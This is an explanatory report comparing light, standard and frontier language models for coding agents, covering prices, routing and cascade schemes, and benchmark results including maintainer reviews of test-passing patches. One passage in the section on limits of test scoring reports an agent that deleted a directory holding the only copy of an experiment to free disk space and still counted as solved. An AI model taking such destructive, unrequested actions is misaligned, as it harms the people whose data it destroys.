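# Which engineering tasks need frontier language models and which cheaper models can do: the evidence on model tiers, routing and escalation

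## Model tiers, coding agents and ways to divide work among models

Software teams use large language models to find bugs, change code and run tests. The companies that sell these models offer several at once. Some neighbours on the price list differ by a factor of four, and the most expensive model costs eighty times as much as the cheapest. A team that sends every job to the strongest model pays for ability that some jobs don't need, while using only the cheapest leads to more failed attempts and the expense of repairing them. Model routing, the practice of deciding which model gets which work, became a research subject around 2023, starting with short questions and answers. Research on routing long programming jobs is more recent.

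### Tiers and prices

A tier is a class of models similar in price and ability. The three tiers are light, standard and frontier. A frontier model is one of the strongest on sale at a given time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. A cheaper model is any model, whatever its size, that costs less per task than the frontier model it is compared with.

Providers charge by the token, a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters each. OpenAI applies separate rates to input (what the model reads), cached input (text it has already read earlier in the session) and output (what it writes), then adds the three amounts together. In December 2026 the list prices, in US dollars per million tokens, were these:

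| Tier | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Light | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Standard | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Standard | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Frontier | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's price page and the GPT-6.2 rows from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The Luna row comes from a price list OpenAI published earlier in the autumn.

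The two firms charge the same for fresh input and output at every tier. The standard tier costs 20 times as much as the light tier, and the frontier tier costs four times as much as the standard tier. Anthropic multiplies Haiku's prices by five once a single request passes 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs 16 times as much as Haiku instead of 80 times. Anthropic also sells Claude Opus 5.5, priced between Sonnet and Fable at $4 for input and $20 for output. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting most everyday coding with Opus 5.5. This is a seller's advice about its own products, and the page gives no measurements to support it.

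These prices change, so a savings percentage from a study holds only for the prices in the month of the study. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents and $1.20, and of its mid-range model by 20%, but didn't change the price of its strongest. The cheapest tier's price has since fallen by another half with GPT-6 Luna.

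The cost of using a model also depends on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much it thinks before it acts. Most current models have this setting, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. Providers bill the thinking as output, the most expensive kind of token.

### How a coding agent works

Suppose a web shop exports its orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. A customer has typed her name as "Lopez, Ana", and the export splits it into two columns. Once somebody has found the right place in the code, fixing the bug takes two lines.

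A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model files, tools and test runs and turns its output into a code change. The model cannot open a file by itself. The harness sends it the bug report and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool request, such as a search of the code for "export". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests one of the files found. Over the next two turns, it writes an edit and then requests a test run. If a test fails, perhaps because the edit also put quotation marks around the prices, the model uses the error message to correct the edit and requests another test run. Once the model treats the work as complete, it replies without a tool request, and the harness stops.

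The model retains nothing between turns, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the first request holds 10,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000 more in search results, file contents and error messages. The twentieth request then holds 48,000 tokens, but the twenty requests total 580,000. Prompt caching discounts text that the same model has already read in the session. Anthropic charges a quarter more than the input price to store text for five minutes. Rereading it then costs a tenth of the input price on Haiku 5.5, a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. One model cannot use another's cache, so switching models mid-session means paying full price for the new model to read the conversation.

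### How SWE-bench sets and scores a task

Most studies that compare model tiers on programming use the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released the original in 2023. They built it from past changes to open-source Python projects that fixed a reported problem and also added or altered tests. For each task, the agent receives the project as it was just before the fix and the text of the problem report, but not the tests that will score its work.

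When the agent stops, a scoring program applies its change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. For the shop's bug, one such test would check that "Lopez, Ana" exports as one column. The second group passed both before and after the repair and must still pass, so an agent that fixes the names but breaks the prices fails. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the share of tasks solved is the resolve rate. Studies that track spending also report cost per solve, which is the total spent on all tasks, including failed ones, divided by the number solved. An agent that spends $50 on 100 tasks and solves 60 has a cost per solve of 83 cents.

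SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in August 2024, after software developers had removed tasks with vague issue reports or unfair tests. The developers judged that about nine in ten of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released the harder SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Its reference solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. Outside researchers can run only the 731 public tasks.

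Both benchmarks have the weakness that models may have been trained on the human fixes to public projects, which are available online. Scale AI tried to limit this by choosing projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse and by keeping some tasks private. Published results for the newest models have also begun to omit the SWE-bench family. Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 lists two agentic coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, but no version of SWE-bench. Studies that do use SWE-bench mostly compare models that are at least a generation old.

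### Four ways to use two tiers

Suppose the shop's team can use Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The team can combine them to fix the comma bug in four ways, which differ in when it uses the expensive model and how much of the work that model does.

The simplest way is to choose a model beforehand. A router, meaning a rule or a model that decides which model gets a task or a step, sends the whole job to Sonnet or to Fable based on the bug report. The rule might be as simple as "reports about one screen go to Sonnet". *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey (2026), describes a more elaborate version, usually a small trained classifier that estimates difficulty from the request alone. This is quick and adds little cost, but the estimate is a guess from a few lines of text. A report about one customer's name doesn't show whether the shop has one export function or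 five copies of it.

The team could instead let Sonnet try first and call Fable only if Sonnet fails. This arrangement is a cascade, and passing the job upward is escalation. Its success depends on the verification gate, the check used to decide whether to accept the cheaper model's work. The shop's test suite is the obvious gate, but it missed this bug before, so a pass proves little unless somebody first adds a test with a comma in it. When the work fails the check, the team pays for two attempts, whether Fable starts from a clean copy of the code or continues from a handoff, the notes that one model leaves for the next on the same task.

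With an advisor, Sonnet does the whole job but can send Fable a question along the way, such as whether the export should wrap names in quotation marks or switch the separator to a semicolon. Fable answers in a paragraph and doesn't edit any files. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) proposes something similar for single questions. It argues that ordinary routing is all or nothing, since a system that picks the large model pays for a complete answer even where a hint would be enough. The advisor setup depends on Sonnet to detect when it needs help, and a model that has misread the bug may not send a question.

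Delegation reverses the roles, so Fable keeps charge of the task and hands parts of it to Sonnet, such as finding every place in the code that writes a CSV file or drafting the missing test. Fable then makes the repair and checks Sonnet's work. Anthropic markets Fable 5.2 partly on this ability and says that in its own testing the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Delegation seems to have little point for a two-line repair, because writing instructions for a helper takes about as many tokens as writing the fix. It makes more sense when a job includes a lot of reading that needs little judgment.

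Any such scheme needs a baseline, and sending all the work to the frontier model is too easy to beat on cost. In an invented example, Sonnet solves 60 of 100 bugs at 25 cents each and Fable solves 80 at a dollar each. A team that flips a coin for each bug will solve about 70, at an average of 62.5 cents. The results of random splits in all proportions form the blind-mixing line, and a router whose results fall on that line is no better than random assignment. The upper bound is the per-task oracle, an imaginary router that always picks the best model for each task. If Fable misses five of the 60 bugs that Sonnet solves, the oracle solves 85, more than Fable alone. It averages about 44 cents a bug because it uses Fable only for the 25 bugs that Fable alone can solve. Real routers fall between the blind-mixing line and the oracle.

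### Where the idea came from

The first widely cited system of this kind was the cascade in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which drew on twelve commercial models whose prices differed by up to two orders of magnitude. One task was to classify financial headlines by whether they indicated that the gold price was going up, going down or neither, or gave no information about it. For this task, the system learned to query a very cheap model first. A small scoring model then rated the answer between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise it queried a second cheap model, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. The cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy on the headlines at 98% lower cost. It saved 73% compared with GPT-4 on sentences from legal rulings, and 59% compared with GPT-3, the best single model, on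 reading-comprehension questions. Part of the gain arose because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, a given cheap model was right and GPT-4 was wrong. The method needs labelled examples that resemble the future work, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Two systems from 2024 choose a model before generating an answer. In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to predict whether a small model's answer would be about as good as a large one's. They reported up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality, but that result was for two closely related models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For Llama 2 paired with the stronger GPT-3.5, *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports a 2.9% drop in quality at the same 40%. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues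 (2024) trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and the far cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, using about 65,000 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, supplemented with judgments by GPT-4. On a set of open-ended chat questions, their best router closed half the quality gap between the two models while sending 13% of the questions to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. Their largest cost saving, 3.66 times, is the ratio of those two shares, so it is a saving over random routing, not over using GPT-4 for every question. On school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the saving for closing half the gap was below 1.5 times, and routers trained on the votes alone did about as well as random routing.

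All three systems handled single questions, each with one prompt and one answer and nothing carried over from earlier questions. Ding and colleagues and Ong and colleagues could therefore measure cost as the share of questions sent to the large model, as if every call cost about the same. That measure doesn't work for an agent session, because a cheaper model that has stopped making progress may take three times as many turns as a stronger one, and each turn includes a longer conversation than the last.

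A router for coding tasks also often lacks the information it needs at the start. A headline about gold is complete when the router receives it, but the difficulty of a bug often becomes clear only after the agent has opened several files. If the agent is switched to another model at that point, the second model has to read what the first one read and may inherit half-finished edits. Checking the output is harder as well. FrugalGPT's scorer had to judge a one-word answer, while a code change can look right, pass the tests and still be wrong in a place no test covers. Even for routers in general, results have been less consistent than early work suggested. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites LLMRouterBench, a large comparison from the same year in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines.

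## Coding tasks scored by tests: where cheaper models fall short

Sending a bug to a cheaper model saves money only if that model can fix it, so a team needs to know the gap between two models on each kind of task, not just the average. Engineers at the chipmaker AMD and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore have measured this gap most directly for coding agents.

### Results by difficulty

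*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models date from mid-2024 to early 2026. All ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, with the same instructions and limits of 250 steps and two hours per task. Because the setup was the same, differences in resolve rate come mostly from the models. But each model attempted each task only once, and an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

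The breakdown by difficulty covers two models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. GLM-4.7 has 355 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion. The tasks fall into three groups, based on the benchmark's estimates of how long each would take an engineer who knows the code.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash solved | GLM-4.7 solved | Difference in tasks (approximate) |
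|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% | 84 |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% | 15 |

GLM-4.7-Flash solved about four-fifths as many of the quickest tasks as GLM-4.7, about half as many in the middle group, and almost none of the longest. GLM-4.7 solved roughly 128 more tasks overall. About 84 of them were in the middle group, because that group is large and GLM-4.7-Flash failed nearly two-thirds of it. Zhou and colleagues describe the gap as concentrated in hard tasks, which is true of the odds on any single task but not of the number of tasks solved. A team with this mix of work that used GLM-4.7 only for tasks of more than an hour would gain only about 15 of the 128.

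The figures for the longest tasks correspond to 1 and 16 tasks solved out of 45. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for GLM-4.7's solve rate on these tasks is about 23% to 50%.

GLM-4.7-Flash was also not the best small model in the study. Its overall resolve rate works out at about 43%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a similarly sized Alibaba model, reached 61.2%, much closer to GLM-4.7's rate of about 69%. Zhou and colleagues analyzed the weaker model more closely because it finished in fewer turns and so cost less to run, which mattered for the escalation simulation they built on the same runs. The steep decline in the table therefore comes from one inexpensive model, and a better small model might decline less.

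The comparison also understates how far cheaper models are from the frontier, because GLM-4.7 wasn't a frontier model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 (R&D World, 2026). Those runs used other harnesses, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that a small open model is considerably further from the frontier than from GLM-4.7.

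GLM-4.7-Flash did solve a few tasks that GLM-4.7 failed. When Zhou and colleagues read some of these runs, the larger model seemed to have over-engineered the repair and broken a test, while the smaller one made a simple fix. They caution that this could be chance, since there was only one run per task.

### How the failures differ

A resolve rate shows how often a model fails, but not how, and the kind of failure affects how easily someone can catch a bad attempt early. A patch that won't run is easy to reject, but one that runs and does the wrong thing may get through.

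*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) sorted failed runs on its benchmark by cause. GPT-5 was given the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one failure type from a list with descriptions. "Wrong solution" means the change is valid code but doesn't solve the problem. "Tool misuse" means the agent used its search, editing or command tools so badly that it couldn't gather information or apply a change. "Lost context" means the conversation grew too long for the model's context window, and "stuck in a loop" means the agent kept repeating itself without reaching a fix. The table below converts the paper's counts to shares of each model's failed runs. The rows don't add up to 100% because the table omits a few smaller types.

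| Model | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Wrong file | Tool misuse | Lost context | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 23% | 4% | 18% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 11% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 23% | 9% | 42% | 1% | 10% |

When Opus 4.1, Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, failed, it had usually submitted a finished change that was wrong. Sonnet 4, one tier below, more often ran out of context or got stuck repeating steps. Qwen3 32B, a small open model, mostly misused its tools, and it edited the wrong file more often than the others. Among these three, the cheaper models failed more at the mechanics of the job than at the thinking. GPT-5 was an exception. It was a frontier model in 2025 and had the best resolve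 rate under these conditions, yet 70% of its failures were tool misuse, a larger share than Qwen's. A likely explanation is that GPT-5 worked poorly with SWE-agent, the harness that Deng and colleagues used, in which case tool errors can reflect the harness as much as the model's tier.

The limits on the runs also affected these results. For the failure analysis, Deng and colleagues stopped each run at 50 turns or $2. Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under those limits but 42.7% in the paper's main results, which apparently had no $2 limit. Some of its failures attributed to lost context or circling may therefore have been slow runs that would have succeeded with a larger budget. The counts are also rough. The paper lists 789 failed runs for GPT-4o on 731 tasks, and the percentages in its text differ by a few points from those in its table.

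Changes across several files separated the models more clearly. All the models performed fairly steadily on single-file problems and worse as the number of files rose, but the gap between frontier and smaller models widened sharply beyond three files. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of problems that touched ten or more files, while the open models solved almost none. Only 20 to 30 tasks were that large, so the exact rates are unreliable. The overall decline is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, in which success fell as the time a human would need rose. An obvious reason is that an agent changing one file has to account for the others it affects, such as every file that calls a function it renames.

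More recent work casts doubt on any method that classifies a failure by how the run ended. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Invalid actions, such as commands that don't work, were the most common mistakes, but they mostly resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. One wrong step made the next step about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If an agent blames the wrong module for a bug on turn 5, it may be issuing one broken command after another by turn 45, and a judge that reads only the last 20 turns will classify the failure as tool misuse. Some of Qwen's and GPT-5's tool errors may therefore have begun as misunderstandings of the problem.

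Rahman and colleagues also found that agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and that in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered more often than other agents because failing tests and error messages revealed errors they had missed. These rates pool frontier and cheaper models, so they don't show which tier recovers better. The findings suggest that a cheaper model is most likely to succeed where the project gives quick and specific feedback. In a project with few tests, an early mistake is more likely to remain uncorrected at the end of the run.

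### Whether tidier code helps

Code quality may also affect how well a cheaper model performs. If cheap models did well on clean files and badly on messy ones, a team could use code quality to decide which files to give them. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, which means improving the structure of the code without changing what it does. A refactoring counted as broken if the program then failed any of its tests.

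They graded the starting code with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains deeply nested logic, overlong functions and similar faults. Half the programs scored 9 or more, which counts as healthy. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the metric, so they have an interest in its being useful.

Five open models with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters all broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. The reduction ranged from about 15% for the weakest model to about 30% for the strongest, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the unhealthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16% when called directly, and 4% and 5% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The difference between healthy and unhealthy programs was not statistically significant in either Claude setup.

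The experiment can't show that stronger systems are unaffected by code quality. To save money, Borg and colleagues tested each Claude setup on only 1,000 programs, and Claude Code broke too few for a useful comparison between healthy and unhealthy code. Its breakage rate was about 27% lower on healthy code, a reduction close to Qwen's, but the confidence interval ran from a 59% reduction to a 31% increase. Claude Code broke few programs partly because it attempted less. Many of its changes only renamed variables or adjusted formatting, and about two-thirds of the programs that still passed their tests had the same quality score as before. It improved the score and passed the tests on 19% of healthy programs and 25% of unhealthy ones, compared with 50% and 69% for Sonnet 4.5 called directly.

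Clean code also did not make up for a weaker model, as Qwen3-Coder-30B broke more of the healthy programs than Sonnet 4.5 broke of the unhealthy ones. The score was a poor guide to individual files, too. Borg and colleagues built simple prediction models from code quality, file size and the language model's uncertainty, but these did only slightly better than guessing at which refactorings would break. Contest code is also very different from most business software, since people write it quickly and throw it away. The result supports cleaning up a codebase before using a cheap model on it, but it gives little help in choosing a model for a given file.

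### Harder tests: features, terminals and long jobs

By mid-2026 SWE-bench Verified had become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Fable 5 solved 95% of it, all but 25 tasks. SWE-bench Pro still left more room for improvement, with Fable 5 at 80.0% and Opus 4.8 at 69.2% in the scores that R&D World collected. The best model in Deng and colleagues' main results from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had solved only 43.6%. Cheaper models varied widely in those earlier results, so it is misleading to treat them as one group. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's light model at the time, solved 39.5%, only four points less than Sonnet 4.5, while the open models Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B solved 27.7% and 16.2%.

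Building a new feature is harder than repairing a bug, and most SWE-bench tasks are repairs. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 feature tasks, made by removing working functions from 24 Python projects. The agent has to write the missing feature, usually well over a hundred lines, from a description and a list of the function names that the tests will call. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench, but it completed 10.5% of the FeatureBench tasks in the OpenHands harness. In the same harness, the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B completed 5.5% and 3.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort completed 4.5%.

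Opus 4.5, the frontier model, completed 21 of the 200 features, against 11 and 7 for the two open models. A team that paid for the frontier tier would still have had to finish about nine features in ten itself. Partial progress shows the difference between the models better than completed tasks do. Opus 4.5 passed an average of 46% of the tests for the missing features, against 26% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 25% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. It also read more than twice as much text per task as either open model, so some of its lead may come from working longer on each task. All three models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

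Terminal-Bench, whose tasks an agent carries out through a computer's command line, gives the best view of how a harder test spreads the tiers apart, because its developers ran the same models on an old version and a new one. Version 3.0 contains 74 tasks across seven domains, including database work, machine learning, business processes and formal proofs. The Terminal-Bench team tested models from mid-2026 on it. (In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation, Sol was the strongest model, Terra the middle one and Luna the cheapest. Sol has since become the name of the standard tier.)

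| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Sonnet 5 solved nearly nine tasks for every ten that Fable 5 solved on version 2.1, but fewer than half as many as Fable on version 3.0. From the version 2.1 results alone, a buyer might reasonably have decided that Fable wasn't worth its price. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, level with Fable, and the open model GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%. GLM's score may understate its ability somewhat, because the team ran it in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic built for its own models.

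Scores on the older version were so close together that rankings were also unreliable. OpenAI's own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which appear in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), put Luna at 84.3% and the more expensive Terra at 82.5%, but the benchmark's team measured the reverse order. Version 3.0 has only 74 tasks, so each one counts for more than a percentage point. The team partly compensated by repeating attempts, plotting between 265 and 370 runs for each of four models. Some tasks require writing a chip design as code, but the published rates pool all seven domains and so don't show the gap between tiers on chip design.

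These scores were soon out of date. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at its highest effort setting, which put it ahead of Fable 5. OpenAI was already using Terminal-Bench 4.0 by the time it launched GPT-6 Astra.

However, the newest coding scores, from November 2026, put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ahead of two other frontier models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, relays Anthropic's figures for FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition which tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, the same three scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra by eight days.

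Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of demanding code changes. Sol's list price is a quarter of Astra's. Despite the close scores, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as the one for everyday work.

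It isn't clear why the gap is only half a point here when the spread on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is wide. The standard tier may have caught up on this kind of work, since GPT-6.2 Sol is newer than any model in the Terminal-Bench table. The tasks also differ, and a benchmark of code changes may reward different abilities from one that includes databases and proofs. OpenAI may also have chosen a flattering comparison. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, gives some reason for caution. It puts Sol at 57 and Astra about five points higher, but the index also covers science and general knowledge, so it can't settle the question for coding.

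The gap between Anthropic's models also varies by benchmark. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable 5.2 barely improves on Opus 5.5 on some published benchmarks and is far ahead on others. It depends too on each model's reasoning effort setting. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored almost the same on FrontierCode as Fable 5.2 at high effort, and that Fable did worse at maximum effort than one setting lower. Choosing different settings can therefore close a published gap between two tiers.

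### Limits of scoring by tests

All these results share weaknesses that could each distort both the scores and the gap between tiers. One is that models may have trained on the public fixes. This is much less likely for the 276 SWE-bench Pro tasks taken from start-ups' private code. Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of those tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 9.1%, compared with 22.7% and 17.6% of the public tasks under the $2 limit. The cheaper model's score fell more, so Opus solved almost twice as many of the private tasks as Sonnet. Prior exposure to the public projects could explain this, but so could harder company code, and the two sets of runs may not have had the same spending limit. Whatever the cause, a small gap on public tasks may not carry over to a team's private codebase.

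Benchmark tasks also come with better instructions than most work does. For SWE-bench Pro, people rewrote each problem report, listed the requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of that drop is unfair to the models, because a good fix fails the test if it uses a different function name. The rest is presumably because it is hard to work out what somebody wants from a vague report. The experiment tested only frontier models, so it doesn't show whether vague instructions hurt cheaper models more. If they do, the published gaps between cheaper and frontier models understate the difference for teams that write one-line bug reports.

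An agent can also do damage while getting a passing result. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job. The run counted as solved, although the directory held the only copy of a long experiment. Tests don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project either, so a human reviewer has to judge that.

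### The measured gaps by kind of task

In the table below, "moderate" evidence means there were enough tasks to trust the direction and rough size of the gap. "Weak" evidence means a few more tasks, or a different pair of models, could change the conclusion.

| Kind of task | Cheaper model | Stronger model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs of under 15 minutes | GLM-4.7-Flash: 62% | GLM-4.7: 77% | Moderate. Zhou and colleagues ran 194 public tasks once each, with one pair of models. |
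| Repairs of 15 minutes to an hour | GLM-4.7-Flash: 36% | GLM-4.7: 68% | Moderate, from 261 tasks in the same study. |
| Repairs of over an hour | GLM-4.7-Flash: 2% | GLM-4.7: 36% | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size, from 45 tasks in the same study. |
| Changes to ten or more files | Open models of 2025: almost none | Opus 4.1 and GPT-5: above 10% | Weak. Deng and colleagues had 20 to 30 such tasks. |
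| Refactoring short programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B: 24% broken | Sonnet 4.5: 15% broken | Moderate for contest code, weak for business software. Borg and colleagues ran 5,000 and 1,000 programs. |
| Building features | DeepSeek-V3.2: 5.5% | Opus 4.5: 10.5% | Weak. Zhou and colleagues, on FeatureBench, had 200 tasks, but the models completed few of them. |
| Hard terminal work | Sonnet 5: 14.6%; GLM 5.2: 5.1% | Fable 5: 33.8% | Moderate. The Terminal-Bench team ran 74 tasks, with models of mid-2026. |
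| Code changes fit to merge | GPT-6.2 Sol: within 0.5 points of Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Weak. The models are current, but the figure is the seller's own, relayed by Newsroom America. |

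## Work graded by people: differences that tests miss

A project's developers may send back a change that passes every test, for example because it duplicates code elsewhere in the project. If cheaper models write such changes more often than frontier models, test scores understate the gap in quality between them. Few studies have checked whether this happens, and most that used human judgment compared strong models with each other.

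### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review patches that language models had written for SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. These four came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are three of the benchmark's twelve projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from earlier benchmark runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

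The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They reviewed on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a model or a person. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was badly written by the project's standards.

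Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test results. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

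METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
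| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on the tests. The maintainers' reviews separated them more, mainly because the maintainers rejected many of GPT-5's working patches for poor code quality. The exact time horizons are not very reliable. SWE-bench gives task lengths only in broad bands, the shortest being "under 15 minutes", so a horizon of two or eight minutes is an extrapolation.

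Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's middle price tier, did better than Opus 4, from what was then its top tier, on both the tests and the maintainers' reviews, though Sonnet was a few months newer. METR attributes most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to better code quality. The study included no light-tier model, so it can't show whether a model like Haiku would lose more under review than its test score suggests.

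The drop also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could just as easily reflect the reviewers' strictness as the projects' standards. Either way, a team's reviewing habits may affect how many patches are accepted as much as its choice between two neighbouring models does.

METR's setup put the models at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But the setup also helped the models, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

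The result matters most for cascades that use a test suite to verify patches, because a team's existing tests are usually weaker than the benchmark's, which people wrote for these particular bugs. The cost of uncaught bad patches is therefore part of any calculation of whether trying a cheaper model first saves money.

### Writing the reviewer's standards into a benchmark

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, so Cognition had them write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Programs and language models grade the patches against the maintainers' standards.

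For each task, the maintainer lists what a good change must do and marks some items as blockers, which would stop a merge if unmet. Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. Another check runs the agent's own new tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A scope check flags oversized changes and edits to unrelated files. A language model judges the change's style and design against the maintainer's written instructions. When a valid solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to it, which avoids one of the unfair failures in SWE-bench Pro.

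A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the listed items that it satisfies.

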